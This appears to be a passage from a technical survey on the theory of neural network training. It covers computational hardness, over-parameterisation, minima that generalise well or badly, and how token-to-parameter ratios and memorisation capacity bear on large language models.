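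*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) surveys the cases that remain hard. With two inputs and two outputs, training a fully connected ReLU network can be as hard as solving arbitrary systems of polynomial inequalities. Training a linear network can be equally hard if some connections are missing, but training a fully connected one reduces to linear regression. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for training ReLU networks of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds into only one other neuron.

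These results are compatible with wide networks being easy to fit, because the problems shown to be hard involve a small, fixed number of neurons. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) observe that the difficulty disappears once there are at least as many neurons as examples. Random hidden weights are then usually good enough, so only the output weights need to be found, which is a convex problem.

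For example, suppose two ReLU neurons produced the labels of 1,000 examples. Recovering neurons like these can be NP-hard when the input dimension is large. But fitting the same labels with 1,000 sigmoid neurons whose hidden weights are random only requires solving 1,000 linear equations, which takes about 700 million arithmetic operations. This involves no search over activation patterns, although the solution may be sensitive to small numerical errors.

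Extra width makes the training labels easy to fit, but the network fits them without learning the rule behind them, and Livni and colleagues expect such large networks to overfit. They also review results showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict how certain small threshold networks label new examples, even if it may use a larger network or a different kind of model.

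### Zero-risk solutions that predict well or badly

The three-point data set has zero-risk solutions that differ greatly in quality. If the true function is |x|, two ReLU neurons can reproduce it everywhere. Six ReLU neurons can instead form narrow spikes of height 1 at −1 and 1 and output zero elsewhere. Both networks fit the labels 1, 0 and 1 exactly. Over the interval from −1 to 1, the first has no error and the second has a mean squared error of about ⅓.

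Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, prove that large networks have some global minima that generalise badly and others that generalise well. A network with at least two hidden layers, with at least 4dn neurons in the first and n in the second, has infinitely many global minima whose functions are almost zero away from the training inputs. Their error is at least half of a fixed lower bound on the size of the target, even if the labels contain no noise. For smooth targets, large enough networks also have infinitely many global minima with almost optimal error, and the paper extends this result to noisy labels. None of these results determines which kind of minimum training will find.

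*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) studies a training rule that picks parameters uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit the training labels to a given precision. The rule is far too slow to use, but because it doesn't favour any of these settings, it separates the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

If a small ReLU network can approximate the true function closely, the randomly chosen large network also predicts well given enough data. This is because the parameter settings that make the large network reproduce the small one take up far more of the parameter space than those that fit the training labels but fail elsewhere. A large network can reproduce a small one in many ways, for instance by varying the weights of neurons that don't affect the output.

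Apart from constants and logarithms, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most the product of the small and large networks' widths and depths, divided by the number of examples n. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2, a large one of width 100 and depth 5, and a million examples, the formula gives 0.5%. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound for suitably deep networks becomes roughly the large network's width times ε, so at a width of 100 it is informative only when well under 1% of the labels are corrupted.

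Weight penalties can also lead to good predictions. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2021), in *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study two-class problems and shallow ReLU networks with at least n + 1 neurons and a slightly different penalty on each neuron. If some ReLU network of bounded weight separates most of the data by a margin γ, every local minimum of the penalised loss has a small classification error on both training and new data.

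The guarantee is weak for modest data sets. With the logistic loss, γ = 0.1, no examples violating the margin and penalty coefficients of at most √n, the bound on the training error is 20% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. The theorem also bounds only the number of misclassified examples, so it does not guarantee that every local minimum is global.

### Large language models

Most large language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, and each token is an example to predict. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of models released up to July 2025. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table distinguishes total from active parameters. The last column gives the storage capacity per training token, calculated by dividing an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter by the tokens per total parameter.

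| Model | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Storage per token, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 | 20 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 214 | 214 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 22 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 | 484 | 0.23 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (2025) | 437.5 | 437.5 | 0.008 |

The capacity estimate comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models memorised their data until they reached this capacity, then began to generalise. Applying the estimate to the models in the table is an extrapolation, but their capacity is far below what full memorisation would require. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters ended training at a loss of 2.99, or 4.3 bits per token. Memorising everything it failed to predict would take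 many times the storage in the last column.

The minimum risk for that model is unknown, so we cannot tell how much of its final loss of 2.99 comes from the entropy floor and how much from any further expressive error and optimisation error.

The gradients also behave differently from those at a zero-risk solution. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that progress slows abruptly early in training, when the gradients of different examples become systematically opposed, so that improving the predictions on some examples makes others worse. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) places language modelling in the under-parameterised regime, where a model has too few dimensions to keep all its skills from interfering with one another.

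Some theory for language models still assumes interpolation. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) assumes it to prove convergence for a rule that raises the step size early in training, and tests the rule on language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. These models almost certainly violate the assumption, so the experiments can show whether the rule is useful but not whether the theorem explains why it works.

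Language models can become over-parameterised when text is scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model for 100 passes over about one-fortieth of the data usually recommended for its size. If that recommendation is Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the model had about two parameters for every token. Its loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 passes, at 4.015, and then rose as the model memorised the training text.

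*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same problem when training on 200 million tokens, where too many passes or too many parameters eventually raised the validation loss. When regularisation, a penalty that discourages an exact fit, was tuned for each model size, validation loss kept falling as models grew. In this setting, getting closer to the lowest possible training loss without that penalty made the predictions worse.
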